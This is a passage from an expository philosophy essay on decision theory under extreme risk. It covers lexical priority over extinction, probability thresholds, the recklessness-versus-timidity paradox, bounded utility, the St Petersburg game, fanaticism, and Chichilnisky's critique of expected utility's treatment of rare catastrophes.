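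The second entry would decide only if both policies carried exactly the same risk of extinction. Almost any large decision changes that risk a little, so exact ties hardly ever happen.

*VNM expected utility theory*, an essay by the mathematician Andrew Critch, describes someone who prefers green socks to red but ranks immortality above any preference about socks. Colour should affect this person's choice only if they know that they can't tell which socks give the better chance of immortality. Until then, they should keep thinking. The most plausible case Critch could imagine of colour deciding the choice was bidding in the last moments of two simultaneous online auctions for socks.

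Critch concludes from this that the first entry behaves almost exactly like ordinary vNM utility, and that the lower entries concern only matters that are unimportant by comparison. He suggests interpreting indifference in vNM theory as the absence of any preference strong enough to justify risking what matters most, which lets us use the theory even when Continuity fails. This works well for socks, but for Walt it means treating A and B as equal in nearly every decision, although they differ by 999,900 good years.

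### Treating small differences as ties

Walt could give quality more influence by treating nearly equal risks as equal. For example, if two options' risks of extinction differ by less than one in a million, he could count them as tied and choose by quality. Shakerinava and colleagues mention a 2015 algorithm that allows each objective some such slack.

| Policy | Chance of extinction | Quality |
|---|---|---|
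| Cautious | 1.0 in a million | 1 |
| Moderate | 1.6 in a million | 2 |
| Bold | 2.2 in a million | 3 |

He prefers Moderate to Cautious, because their risks tie and Moderate has the higher quality. He prefers Bold to Moderate for the same reason. But the risks of Bold and Cautious differ by 1.2 in a million, which is too much for a tie, so he prefers Cautious to Bold. His preferences form a cycle, which violates Transitivity, and a dealer could exploit him as the lawyer exploited Ana.

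He could instead measure every risk against that of the safest policy on offer. With all three available, Cautious is the safest, only Moderate is close enough to it, and he picks Moderate. If Cautious is unavailable, Moderate is the safest, Bold is close enough to it, and he picks Bold. Losing a policy he wasn't going to choose has changed his choice, so he has no fixed ranking of the policies.

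Rounding every risk to the nearest millionth would restore a fixed and transitive ranking, but two policies whose risks differ by a trillionth could still round to different values, and the safer one would then rank higher regardless of quality. Rounding also violates Independence. Mixing each policy half and half with the same third lottery halves the gap between their risks, which can make the rounded risks equal. Quality then decides the ranking, and the preference can reverse.

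### Thresholds

Another option is to ignore a risk when it is small enough. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) challenges this approach for absolute moral prohibitions. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and you don't know whether the skier means to. If it is always wrong to kill someone who threatens others unintentionally, you need to know how sure you must be that the threat is intentional before you may kill the skier.

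Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the challenge to every kind of lexical priority. If any chance of violating the higher value rules out an action, almost nothing is permissible. If only certainty rules it out, the priority almost never has any effect, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a threshold in between. Suppose it is 1%, and each of two actions brings great benefits at a 0.9% risk of extinction. Each action is permissible whether or not you take the other, but taking both is not, because the combined risk is about 1.8%. Huemer finds it hard to believe that two actions can be right independently of each other and wrong together.

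The natural reply is to apply the threshold to everything a person does, and Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so the rule would prohibit the whole system. If each jury counts only its own verdicts, one jury might convict when it is 95% sure of guilt, while another that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would have to be 99% sure.

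Both problems get worse over long periods. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000, and every year civilisation takes a one-in-100,000 risk of extinction for some large benefit. Each year's risk is only a tenth of the threshold, but the chance of surviving a million such years is about one in 22,000. If the threshold applies to the whole of history, the total risk reaches it after ten years, and every later generation must refuse risks that its ancestors were free to take.

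Huemer also considers a limit on the risk to any one person. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% rules out shooting the brother but allows destroying a city, because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. The soldier would therefore have to destroy a city.

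### Dividing up the outcomes

Martin Smith examines a rule that removes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, adjusts the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then compares lists as before. If the threshold is one in 50 million, the rule permits you to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills when the drive has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. Without the threshold, lexical priority for lives would require you to leave the friend in pain.

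Which outcomes the rule lets you ignore depends on how you divide them up, a problem that Barrington (2022) calls partition sensitivity in *Deontological decision theory*. To adapt Smith's example, suppose your friend swallows one pill at random from 100 million identical-looking pills, ten of which are deadly. If "my friend swallows a deadly pill" is one outcome, its chance is one in ten million, which is too high to ignore. If each deadly pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 100 million, and you may ignore all ten. If each harmless pill also counts as a separate outcome, you ignore everything that could happen and have nothing left to compare.

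Histories are easy to divide in this way because everything in them has a date. In the example of a one-in-100,000 risk every year, the chance of extinction in any particular hour is about one in 900 million. Someone who treats extinction in each hour as a separate outcome will ignore all of these outcomes. The only one left is that civilisation survives the whole million years, so the rule treats survival as certain when its real chance is one in 22,000.

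In *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Chad Lee-Stronach defends lexical priority and proposes ignoring an outcome only if its probability is low compared with that of the most likely outcome. This rule always leaves at least one outcome to consider, but Smith points out that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones a person ignores.

Smith's own solution is to also measure risk by how much explanation an outcome would require. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes, so you may ignore it. Picking a deadly pill at random from a pile that contains some would need no special explanation, so you can't ignore it. The same is true of each deadly pill considered separately, so dividing the outcome into one outcome per pill doesn't let you ignore it either.

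The solution works better for accidents than for lotteries. By the same reasoning, picking the only deadly pill out of a trillion would need no special explanation either, so you would have to let your friend's headache continue rather than take that chance. The lotteries in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory are all random draws like this one. So if the extra one-in-a-trillion risk comes from a random draw, Smith's measure doesn't change Walt's choice between the energy policies.

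### Rules about acts

Some defenders of absolute rules reject the idea that a rule against killing must become a rule about probabilities of killing.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that such rules apply to intentional acts, and that risk changes which act a person performs. He describes a truck driver who could reach a famine-stricken town in time by crossing farmland. If children often play there, out of the driver's sight, crossing is wrong. In the harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, the driver may be required to cross. Tenenbaum accepts that likelihood can matter here, but denies that we should multiply the wrongness of killing a child by its probability, because driving across a field that is almost certainly empty is a different act from killing a child.

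Someone who believes that killing is always wrong can therefore keep that belief without worrying about one-in-a-trillion chances. The approach helps Walt less, because his priority concerns an outcome rather than an act. He could adopt a rule against deliberately ending civilisation and rank everything else by ordinary expected utility, but he would then accept some small risk of extinction for the sake of A. That would mean giving up the preference that violated Continuity.

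Uncertainty can also affect whether a rule applies. Huemer considers whether a rule against intentionally harming the innocent forbids harming someone who is only probably guilty. The harm is intentional, and the uncertainty is about whether the victim is innocent, so a defender of the rule still has to say how likely innocence must be for the rule to forbid the act.

### Histories as sequences of events

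Hausner's theorem treats each history as a single outcome. Shakerinava and colleagues extend it to sequences of events by adding an axiom they call memorylessness. Once an event has happened, a person must rank the possible continuations just as they would have ranked them on their own. The exception is a terminal event, after which nothing makes any difference. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

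u(eτ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a table of multipliers that takes the place of a discount factor. For a terminal event, every multiplier is zero. Otherwise the table has the same form as L, so a lower entry can depend on a higher one but not the reverse.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries a particular person needs, but Shakerinava and colleagues found that two are enough under a condition they call Safety First. Under this condition, there is one kind of unsafe outcome, and any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If the person also satisfies Continuity when comparing safe lotteries, each safe outcome gets the list (0, v), where v is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The person chooses the lottery with the higher chance of safety, and compares expected utility only if those chances are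 equal. Walt fits this description, since subtracting 1 from his first entries gives A = (0, 1), B = (0, 0) and C = (−1, 0).

For sequences, the two entries after an event that doesn't end everything are

u_1(eτ) = u_1(τ),

u_2(eτ) = (1 + u_1(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u_2(τ).

The multiplier γ(e) can discount the quality of later events, but nothing discounts safety. A 1% chance of disaster 10,000 years from now therefore counts as much as a 1% chance of disaster tomorrow.

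The factor 1 + u_1(τ) is the chance that everything after e will be safe. If disaster is certain to follow, this factor is zero and the reward for e disappears. A million flourishing years that end in the unsafe event are then exactly as bad as the unsafe event today. This is a serious problem if the unsafe event is extinction, since civilisation will presumably end some day, and A, B and C would then all have the list (−1, 0). To avoid this, Walt has to give priority to surviving a particular danger or period, and then explain why survival matters so much less once it is over.

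Shakerinava and colleagues wrote with AI safety in mind, where a designer might want a system to put staying confined ahead of all its other goals. Designers often set a limit on risk instead and pursue other goals within it. That method violates Independence as well as Continuity, and the best plan may involve choosing at random. With ordered lists, a finite problem always has a best plan that doesn't randomise if every multiplier on the diagonal of Γ is below one. The safety multiplier in the two-entry formula is exactly one, so this guarantee doesn't directly cover that formula.

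### Is Continuity a requirement of reason?

A full money pump doesn't work on Walt, because he accepts a trade only if it raises his list. But he will give up a great deal to remove a tiny risk. Suppose he has a lottery that gives A except for a one-in-a-trillion chance of C. A dealer offers to replace it with A for certain, shortened by 1,000 years. Walt accepts, and he would give up the same 1,000 years to remove a risk a billion times smaller.

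In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this irrational because Walt pays a fixed amount for a change that will almost certainly bring him nothing. Gustafsson admits that the principle against such payments is less secure than the one behind ordinary money pumps, where the person is certain to lose. Walt can reply that he bought protection against the one outcome that no number of good years could make up for. Gustafsson calls this willingness to pay fanatical, but allows that infinitely strong preferences might justify it. The argument therefore won't persuade someone who already believes in lexical priority.

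Blume and colleagues report the view that theorists assumed Continuity more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. One reason to agree is that no finite number of choices could prove that someone violates Continuity, because a large enough finite weight on survival would lead to the same choices.

Consistency alone doesn't require Continuity, but there is still good reason to accept it. Few people, on reflection, would give up 999,900 good years to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk, and the usual ways of softening Walt's preference violate other axioms or make his choices depend on how he describes the outcomes. Huemer recommends giving the higher value a very large but finite weight, and multiplying that weight by the probability when the outcome is uncertain. If Walt set the utility of B at 0.999, he would gamble B for A only when the risk of extinction was below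 one in 1,000. He would still care far more about surviving the present danger than about anything that came after it.

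## Must very long futures make us either reckless or timid about small risks?

Continuity requires a person to accept some risk of extinction for a better future, but it doesn't settle how much more risk they should accept as that future gets longer. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to give a sensible answer.

In one thought experiment, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years, but the chance that it works is below one in 10^21, and you die that night. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a similar series of offers in 2009 as "the Lifespan Dilemma",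 building on an argument by Wei Dai.

The devil could make the same offers to a civilisation, with years of flourishing in place of years of life. Walt, who puts survival before everything else, would refuse even the first trade. Most people would accept it but find it hard to say where to stop.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Each ticket seems better than the one before, yet the last seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any ranking of such gambles must have at least one of three features:

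- *Recklessness.* However good a certain payoff is, and however small a probability, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better.
- *Timidity.* For some payoffs, no finite increase in size makes up for a tiny cut in probability, however strictly we define "tiny".
- *Non-transitivity.* One gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, but the first is not better than the third.

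The argument starts with any certain payoff. If the ranking is not timid, we can always lower the probability slightly and raise the payoff enough to make the new gamble better than the last. If each step cuts the probability by 0.1%, it falls below one in a million after about 13,800 steps, and more steps bring it as low as we like. By Transitivity, the final gamble is better than the original certain payoff, so the ranking is reckless.

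If a person gave up Transitivity, the devil could charge them to swap the last ticket for the first and then start again, much as the lawyer exploited Ana. So the serious choice is between recklessness and timidity. Philosophers often call recklessness "fanaticism". *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) describes it as a willingness to make any finite sacrifice for a tiny chance of a large enough gain.

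### Where a bounded utility function stops

Whether someone who maximises expected utility is reckless or timid depends on whether their utility has an upper limit. Suppose getting nothing has zero utility. If utility has no limit, then for any payoff x and any positive probability p, some payoff y has more than 1/p times the utility of x. A chance p of y is then better than x for certain, so the person is reckless. If utility has a limit, the person is timid, because a payoff close enough to the limit leaves too little room for improvement to justify a given risk, however small.

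Suppose Paula's utility for t happy years is t/(t + 1000), which gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it.

| Trades accepted | Happy years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.4985 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9852 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.9940 | 0.9930 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.9930 | 0.9929 |

Paula accepts six trades and refuses the seventh, turning down ten million years in place of one million to avoid a 0.1% cut in the probability. A bigger prize would not change her mind, because even if the seventh ticket offered a trillion years, its expected utility would be less than 0.999^7, or about 0.993021, while the sixth ticket's is about 0.993022. Replacing the 1,000 in her utility function with a billion would only delay her refusal until the thirteenth trade.

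Paula's function may reflect a dislike of gambling rather than a view that later years add less to a life. But on Buchak's theory, which separates the two, a dislike of gambling does not prevent recklessness. Nora treats a very small probability as about half its real size, so the devil can still get her to accept the gamble by doubling the prize.

The four axioms allow utility functions to be bounded or unbounded. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have finitely many outcomes, so even if someone's utility equals their number of happy years, every lottery has a finite expected utility and they can satisfy all four axioms.

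### What a limit costs

Timidity can require refusing offers that look even better than the devil's. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that, once activated, it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of cases and 999 in the rest. The next modification raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks the original raffle is at least as good as this one must reject at least one modification, although each saves one fewer person in an unlikely case and ten times as many in a case 99 times as likely.

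A limit also makes the right choice on Earth depend on events in places that nobody here can reach or affect. Suppose Paula applies her function to the total number of flourishing years in the universe, and can add either 1,000 years for certain or 100,000 years with a probability of 10%. If there has been no other civilisation, the certain option adds 0.5 to her expected utility and the gamble adds 0.099, so she should choose the certain option. If a civilisation in another galaxy flourished for a million years before dying out, the gamble adds about nine times as much as the certain option, so she should gamble.

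This breaks no axiom, and someone who mainly wants civilisation to have flourished somewhere can reasonably take more risks once it has. The dependence is harder to accept for someone who thinks each extra life matters equally, whatever happened elsewhere.

Paula's caution can look extreme even when no probability is small. Suppose ten billion happy years bring her so close to the limit that all further happy years together matter less to her than one second of misery. A fair coin will give her ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. She would refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 happy years if this also made the misery one second longer.

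A limit on utility also does not stop people from betting on unlikely outcomes. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the citizens of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They can either modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, or benefit a few people if the records are false. If the records are true, history is already so close to the limit that the benefit adds almost no utility. A person with bounded utility might therefore choose to help the few, even though the records are probably true.

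Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) shows that bounded theories can favour an option that is better for no one and worse for some, if the value of an outcome depends on total welfare. Suppose a single coin toss will give 1,000 people either 10 units of welfare each or nothing, measured in each person's own vNM utility. The alternative gives each of them 4 units for certain. Everyone prefers the toss, which gives each person 5 units on average. But if Paula applies her function to total welfare, the toss has an expected utility of 0.45 and the alternative 0.8, so she chooses the option that everyone considers worse.

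Paula can reply that one toss for everybody risks leaving the whole population with nothing, and that no individual's preferences reflect this risk. This reply is strongest when the shared loss is extinction. But it means giving up the principle that one gamble is better overall than another if it is better for every individual.

A lower limit is harder to defend, because another year of misery does not seem to matter less after many others. If Paula's function were the same for misery but with a minus sign, she would choose a 99.3% chance of ten million years of misery over a 99.4% chance of one million.

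### A gamble better than all its prizes

Without an upper limit, a different problem appears when a lottery can have infinitely many outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n units, such as happy years. Suppose a player's utility is the number of years. A version that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails has an expected utility of

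½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + … + (1/2^n) × 2^n = n.

The full game is better than every shortened version, so it is better than any finite number of years. But every outcome of the game is a finite number of years, so the game is better than each of its own outcomes.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the St Petersburg game has no fair value. It is worth more than every finite prize. But anything worth more than every finite prize is also worth more than the game, because the game is certain to pay a finite prize. They describe Lin, who values each extra dollar equally however many she has and owns a ticket for the game. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate game with the same rules, and Lin spends $50 on the journey. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any fixed sum, so she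 keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she could have predicted this before setting out.

Lin's preferences violate Countable Independence, which extends Independence to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries. Suppose each lottery in one infinite list is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and we mix the lotteries in each list with the same probabilities. Countable Independence requires the first mixture to be at least as good as the second, and strictly better if any lottery in the first list with a positive probability is strictly better than its counterpart.

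The St Petersburg game S is a mixture of its prizes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of copies of itself with the same probabilities, because choosing at random among identical games makes no difference. S is better than each of its prizes, so Countable Independence implies that S is better than itself, which is impossible.

Continuity fails too, because no chance of playing S is exactly as good as, say, a century. A chance p of playing S is better than the same chance of playing the version that stops after n tosses, which is worth pn years. Since n can be as large as we like, any chance of playing S, however small, is better than any fixed number of years.

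These problems do not depend on expected utility theory. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone with reckless preferences can construct a similar game. Such a person picks a payoff so good that a 1/2 chance of it beats some starting payoff, then another so good that a 1/4 chance of it beats the previous one, and so on. The game that offers all these chances together is again better than each of its outcomes.

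One reply is to exclude such games. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell, 2023) explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory puts no limit on the utility of outcomes but does not allow any single gamble to have payoffs of unlimited utility. This keeps the theory consistent, and nobody will ever offer Lin a real St Petersburg ticket. But it is hard to say why a person who can value every prize in the game could not value the game itself. Excluding such games would also require knowing some limit on how well any particular action could turn out.

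Defenders of Lin can also say that familiar rules of choice fail in infinite cases. For example, if every available plan is worse than some other, nobody can be blamed for choosing a plan they could have improved on. Russell and Isaacs answer that Lin has no such excuse, because staying at home was better than what she did and no other plan was certain to be better than staying at home. They add that the usual arguments for Independence, which involve people who reverse their preferences when they learn the answer to a question, apply equally well to Countable Independence, where the only difference is that the question has infinitely many possible answers.

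### Why dropping Continuity is not enough

Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that the problem does not come from Continuity alone, although the St Petersburg game violates that axiom and there are independent reasons to doubt it. If preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Countable Independence, an ordered and possibly infinite list of utilities represents them, as in Hausner's theorem, but every utility in the list must be bounded. If the preferences also satisfy Continuity, a single bounded utility function is enough.

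Walt's preferences show why the limits remain. His first entry records whether civilisation survives the present danger. Suppose his second entry is the number of good years after that, with no upper limit. All futures in which civilisation survives have the same first entry, so he compares lotteries among them by the second. He therefore prefers a St Petersburg game with good years as prizes, and no risk to survival, to each of its outcomes, just as someone with a single utility function did.

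Russell's theorem still allows some values to be infinitely greater than others, but it rules out an endless series of goods, each infinitely better than the last. For example, someone could rank a place in heaven above any number of happy years on earth and satisfy Countable Independence, provided that the utility of earthly years has a limit. Giving the St Petersburg game an infinite utility does not prevent recklessness. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) does this with numbers called hyperreals, and its theory still ranks any finite chance of an infinitely valuable option above every finite good.

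### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, and some philosophers still defend the idea. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting, which ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. This version avoids the problem of the deadly pills because it does not depend on how finely we divide the outcomes.

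It is hard to choose how thin the slices should be. If each slice is one in a million, a person who values all years equally will accept about 13,800 of the devil's trades, leaving about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the night. If each slice is 1%, the person stops after about 4,600 trades, with only a 1% chance of surviving, and also ignores a 0.9% risk of extinction. Tiny differences in probability near the threshold also matter far too much. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives counts for less than a chance just above it of creating one life, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a per cent. A defender can blur this sudden change by making the threshold vague, since it is also vague which gambles are absurd, but that does not explain the change.

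Tail discounting also violates Independence. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000, and Oskar prefers a 0.2% chance of a billion happy years to one happy year for certain. If we mix each option with a 90% chance of nothing, the chance of a billion years falls to 0.02%, so he ignores it and prefers the 10% chance of one year. Like Nora, he can lose money when a lottery takes place in stages, but could avoid this by sticking to a plan. Kosonen explores what can be said for discounting small probabilities, but considers the money pump based on Independence a difficult challenge for it.

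Discounting also may not keep tiny chances from dominating decisions about the future. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that most such decisions involve small changes to moderate probabilities. For example, humanity might have a 50% chance of surviving the century, and a safety programme might raise that by one in a billion. Survival and extinction are both far too likely to ignore, so tail discounting gives the change its full weight. A bounded utility function can also give it great weight if the difference between survival and extinction takes up much of the scale.

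Tarsney proves that no rule can always forbid sacrifices for such tiny changes if three plausible assumptions hold: preferences do not form a cycle, they obey a minimal principle about clearly better gambles, and any outcome can be made better or worse. He suggests allowing incomplete preferences instead. Paula could then have two utility functions, one bounded and the other equal to the number of years. The seventh trade is worse on her bounded function and better on the other, so she may accept or refuse it. She is still timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because no prize would make her prefer the seventh ticket to the sixth, but she no longer has to refuse the trade.

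### The case for fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness. In *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, he imagines someone with $2,000 to give away. The money could buy malaria nets that will certainly prevent one death, or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. A fanatic will fund the research if it has even a tiny chance of making enormous numbers of good lives possible.

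*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's, and they may have to let tiny differences in probability decide their choices. Their choices may also depend on events they cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt. And they may fail to rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

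Kosonen sets out a particularly strong form of the argument about remote events. Suppose one option creates one happy life for certain, and another has a 25% chance of creating six. Neither option affects a distant planet, which will have no happy lives if the gamble would succeed. If the gamble would fail, the planet will have one, two, three, four or five happy lives, and each of these numbers has an overall probability of 15%. The table gives the probability of each total across both places.

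| Total happy lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option | 25% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Gamble | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 25% |

The gamble is clearly better overall, because it differs only in moving 10 percentage points of probability from a total of one life to a total of six. If the distant planet is irrelevant to the choice, the gamble must also be better without it. The same reasoning works for smaller probabilities with a longer list of possible populations. When the chance of success is one in a million, a prize of just over a million lives is enough to make the gamble better.

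Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind this argument cannot be true without exception. Take a St Petersburg game W that creates 2^n lives, and two games X and Y that have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer. W is better than X and better than Y. If distant events are irrelevant, then playing W both here and on a distant planet is better than playing X here and Y there. But we can arrange the games so that the totals are always equal:

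- Both copies of W depend on the same coin tosses, so they always create the same number of lives.
- An extra coin decides how X and Y turn out. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y change places.

X and Y each still have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, a 1/8 chance of creating seven, and so on. Together, they always create twice as many lives as W, so two copies of W cannot be better after all. So if only the number of lives matters, even fanatics must sometimes let distant events affect their ranking. They could say that this happens only in lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, but they would need to explain why distant events are relevant only there.

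Wilkinson's argument about learning more has the same weakness. Lin, who is a fanatic about money, set out to swap her ticket even though she could have known that she would refuse the swap once she learned what the other ticket was worth.

Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. If some finite reward is so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it beats any certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward is at least as attractive. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost sure that an infinitely good outcome is impossible, and who can spend their resources on either building a utopia or researching whether they are wrong. If they are obsessed with infinite rewards, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and continue however often it fails. Today, the two aims may largely coincide, because helping civilisation survive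 also gives it time to discover whether an infinite reward is possible.

Someone who rejects fanaticism may still find it hard to escape unless they are completely certain that it is wrong. Suppose Paula gives some weight to the view that every happy year matters equally, and averages the utilities from that view with her own. The average has no upper limit, however small the weight, so she becomes reckless. She could refuse to average and follow the view she finds most plausible. She could also object that the two views share no common scale, which was the difficulty with adding Ruth's utilities to Sam's. But Beckstead and Thomas show that she will still be reckless if she applies expected utility theory to her moral uncertainty and respects any ranking on which all the views she takes seriously agree.

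The best defence of fanaticism may be that intuitions about huge numbers are unreliable, as the case of the long-lived oyster suggested. This is a reason to distrust the sense that the devil's last ticket is worthless. But this defence does not help with the St Petersburg game, because the problem there comes from a proof rather than an intuition.

### Does the future have an expected value?

The problem games so far have been imaginary, but Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the real future may be such a game. He assumes that a life matters equally whenever it happens, that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, and that the best option has the highest expected value. If the expected value of the future is undefined, these assumptions imply that no option is ever better than any other.

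His model begins with a civilisation that spreads into isolated clusters, so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach another. In any period, each cluster may die out or found a new one, and founding one is at least as likely as dying out. The total number of years that all the clusters survive is then certain to be finite, but very large totals are not unlikely enough to keep the average finite. Life in these clusters might also be good or bad. Wilkinson uses a simpler distribution with the same key features, in which the probability density of a total value v is

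p(v) = a/(b + |v|√|v|),

where a and b are positive constants. To find the expected value, we multiply each v by its density and add up the results. For large v, the product shrinks only as fast as 1/√v, so the good outcomes contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity. The difference between them is undefined.

Even a small probability that the model is right makes the expected value of the whole future undefined. You then can't use expected value to compare saving a child with choosing a different breakfast cereal, because neither option has one.

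We might doubt the model because endless growth may be physically impossible, or because some disaster might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that we don't know either of these things, and that any chance we're wrong about them brings the problem back. A sceptic can respond that even if we must take every possible outcome seriously, we need not take every possible probability distribution seriously. Wilkinson considers this response when he discusses the chance that someone will one day play an imaginary game of this kind, but he thinks it is less convincing against his model of the future.

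Imposing a maximum on the value of the future would make its expected value finite, but that expected value would then depend mostly on the maximum chosen. If good futures are somewhat more likely than bad ones in the model, the expected value grows roughly with the square root of the maximum. Raising the maximum a hundredfold therefore raises the expected value about tenfold, and nobody has evidence about where the maximum should be.

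A utility function with both an upper and a lower limit solves the problem, because the average of bounded numbers is always finite. It also gives sensible answers in simple cases. For example, it ranks saving a child above doing nothing, all else being equal. Wilkinson treats this as a new argument for caution about risk, but not a decisive one, because he thinks expected value theory can be extended instead.

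In Invariant Value Theory, the extension he discusses, we rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignore an equally thin slice of probability at each end, and average the rest. We then find the number this average approaches as the slices get thinner. For the symmetrical version of Wilkinson's model, that number is always zero because the good and bad outcomes cancel out. A further refinement compares two options by the difference between them at each point in the ranking, so it can handle cases where good futures are more likely than bad ones.

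This refined theory violates Independence, and Wilkinson points out that any theory that satisfies Independence in this setting must give up some other plausible principle. The refined theory is also more extreme than the recklessness of the devil's trades. In his model, if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance that humanity survives to reach it, however small, is worth more than saving any finite number of people alive today.

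## Does expected utility neglect rare catastrophes and the far future?

Someone who maximises expected utility may choose entirely on the basis of a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. By contrast, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, who co-wrote the survey about the deadly pill, argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms lead to neglect of very unlikely catastrophes, and that discounting lets present interests override future ones. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996) sets out her objection to discounting, and *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks* (2000) sets out her objection to the axioms.

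### Changing what happens in rare events

Chichilnisky describes an option by its outcome in each possible state of the world. Suppose a ranking puts option X above option Y, and we change the outcomes of both options in some event, such as a large asteroid impact, however we like. She calls the ranking insensitive to rare events if, for every such X and Y, there is a probability ε above zero such that no changes confined to an event rarer than ε can reverse the order.

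Her lemma is that expected utility is insensitive in this sense whenever utility is bounded. Suppose utilities lie between −1 and 1, and X's expected utility is 0.01 higher than Y's. Changing X's outcomes in an event with probability p lowers its expected utility by at most 2p, which happens if its utility there falls from 1 to −1. Changing Y's outcomes raises its expected utility by at most 2p. X's lead therefore shrinks by at most 4p, so an event rarer than 0.25% cannot reverse the order. In general, if utilities lie between −K and K and the lead is d, the threshold is d/4K. (Chichilnisky's own proof uses the more cautious d/6K.)

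*The topology of fear* (2009) traced expected utility's insensitivity to rare events to an axiom of Arrow's called monotone continuity. Take a sequence of events that shrinks to nothing, such as an impact by an asteroid more than one kilometre wide, then more than two, then more than three, and so on. Suppose X is better than Y, and we replace the outcome of either option with some fixed outcome in one of these events. The axiom requires that X still be better if the event is far enough along the sequence. Arrow illustrated this with the example of risking death for a cent. Chichilnisky proved that a ranking obeys monotone continuity exactly when it is insensitive to rare events.

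She regards von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity as another form of the same idea, but the two axioms are different. Continuity is about varying the probabilities in a mixture of lotteries, and it doesn't require an infinite sequence of ever rarer events.

### What the lemma proves

The threshold depends on the size of X's lead over the other option. If the lead is 0.01, no event with a probability below 0.25% can matter. If the lead is one millionth, an event with a probability of one in four million might.

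Suppose extinction has a utility of −1, and two policies both lead to a future with a utility of 0.5, except that the second adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. The second policy's expected utility is lower by 1.5 millionths, so a person who maximises expected utility will choose the first. If the second policy were better by 0.01 in other respects, they would choose it, but only because that gain outweighs the extra risk. To ignore extinction altogether, they would need a single threshold for every pair of options, such as a rule that treats all probabilities below one in a million as zero, and the lemma doesn't establish such a threshold.

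The lemma also depends on utility being bounded. If utility has no lower bound, a bad enough outcome can reverse any ranking, however rare the event. Chichilnisky assumes bounded utility to avoid the St Petersburg paradox, so her lemma is closely related to the timidity of bounded utility functions.

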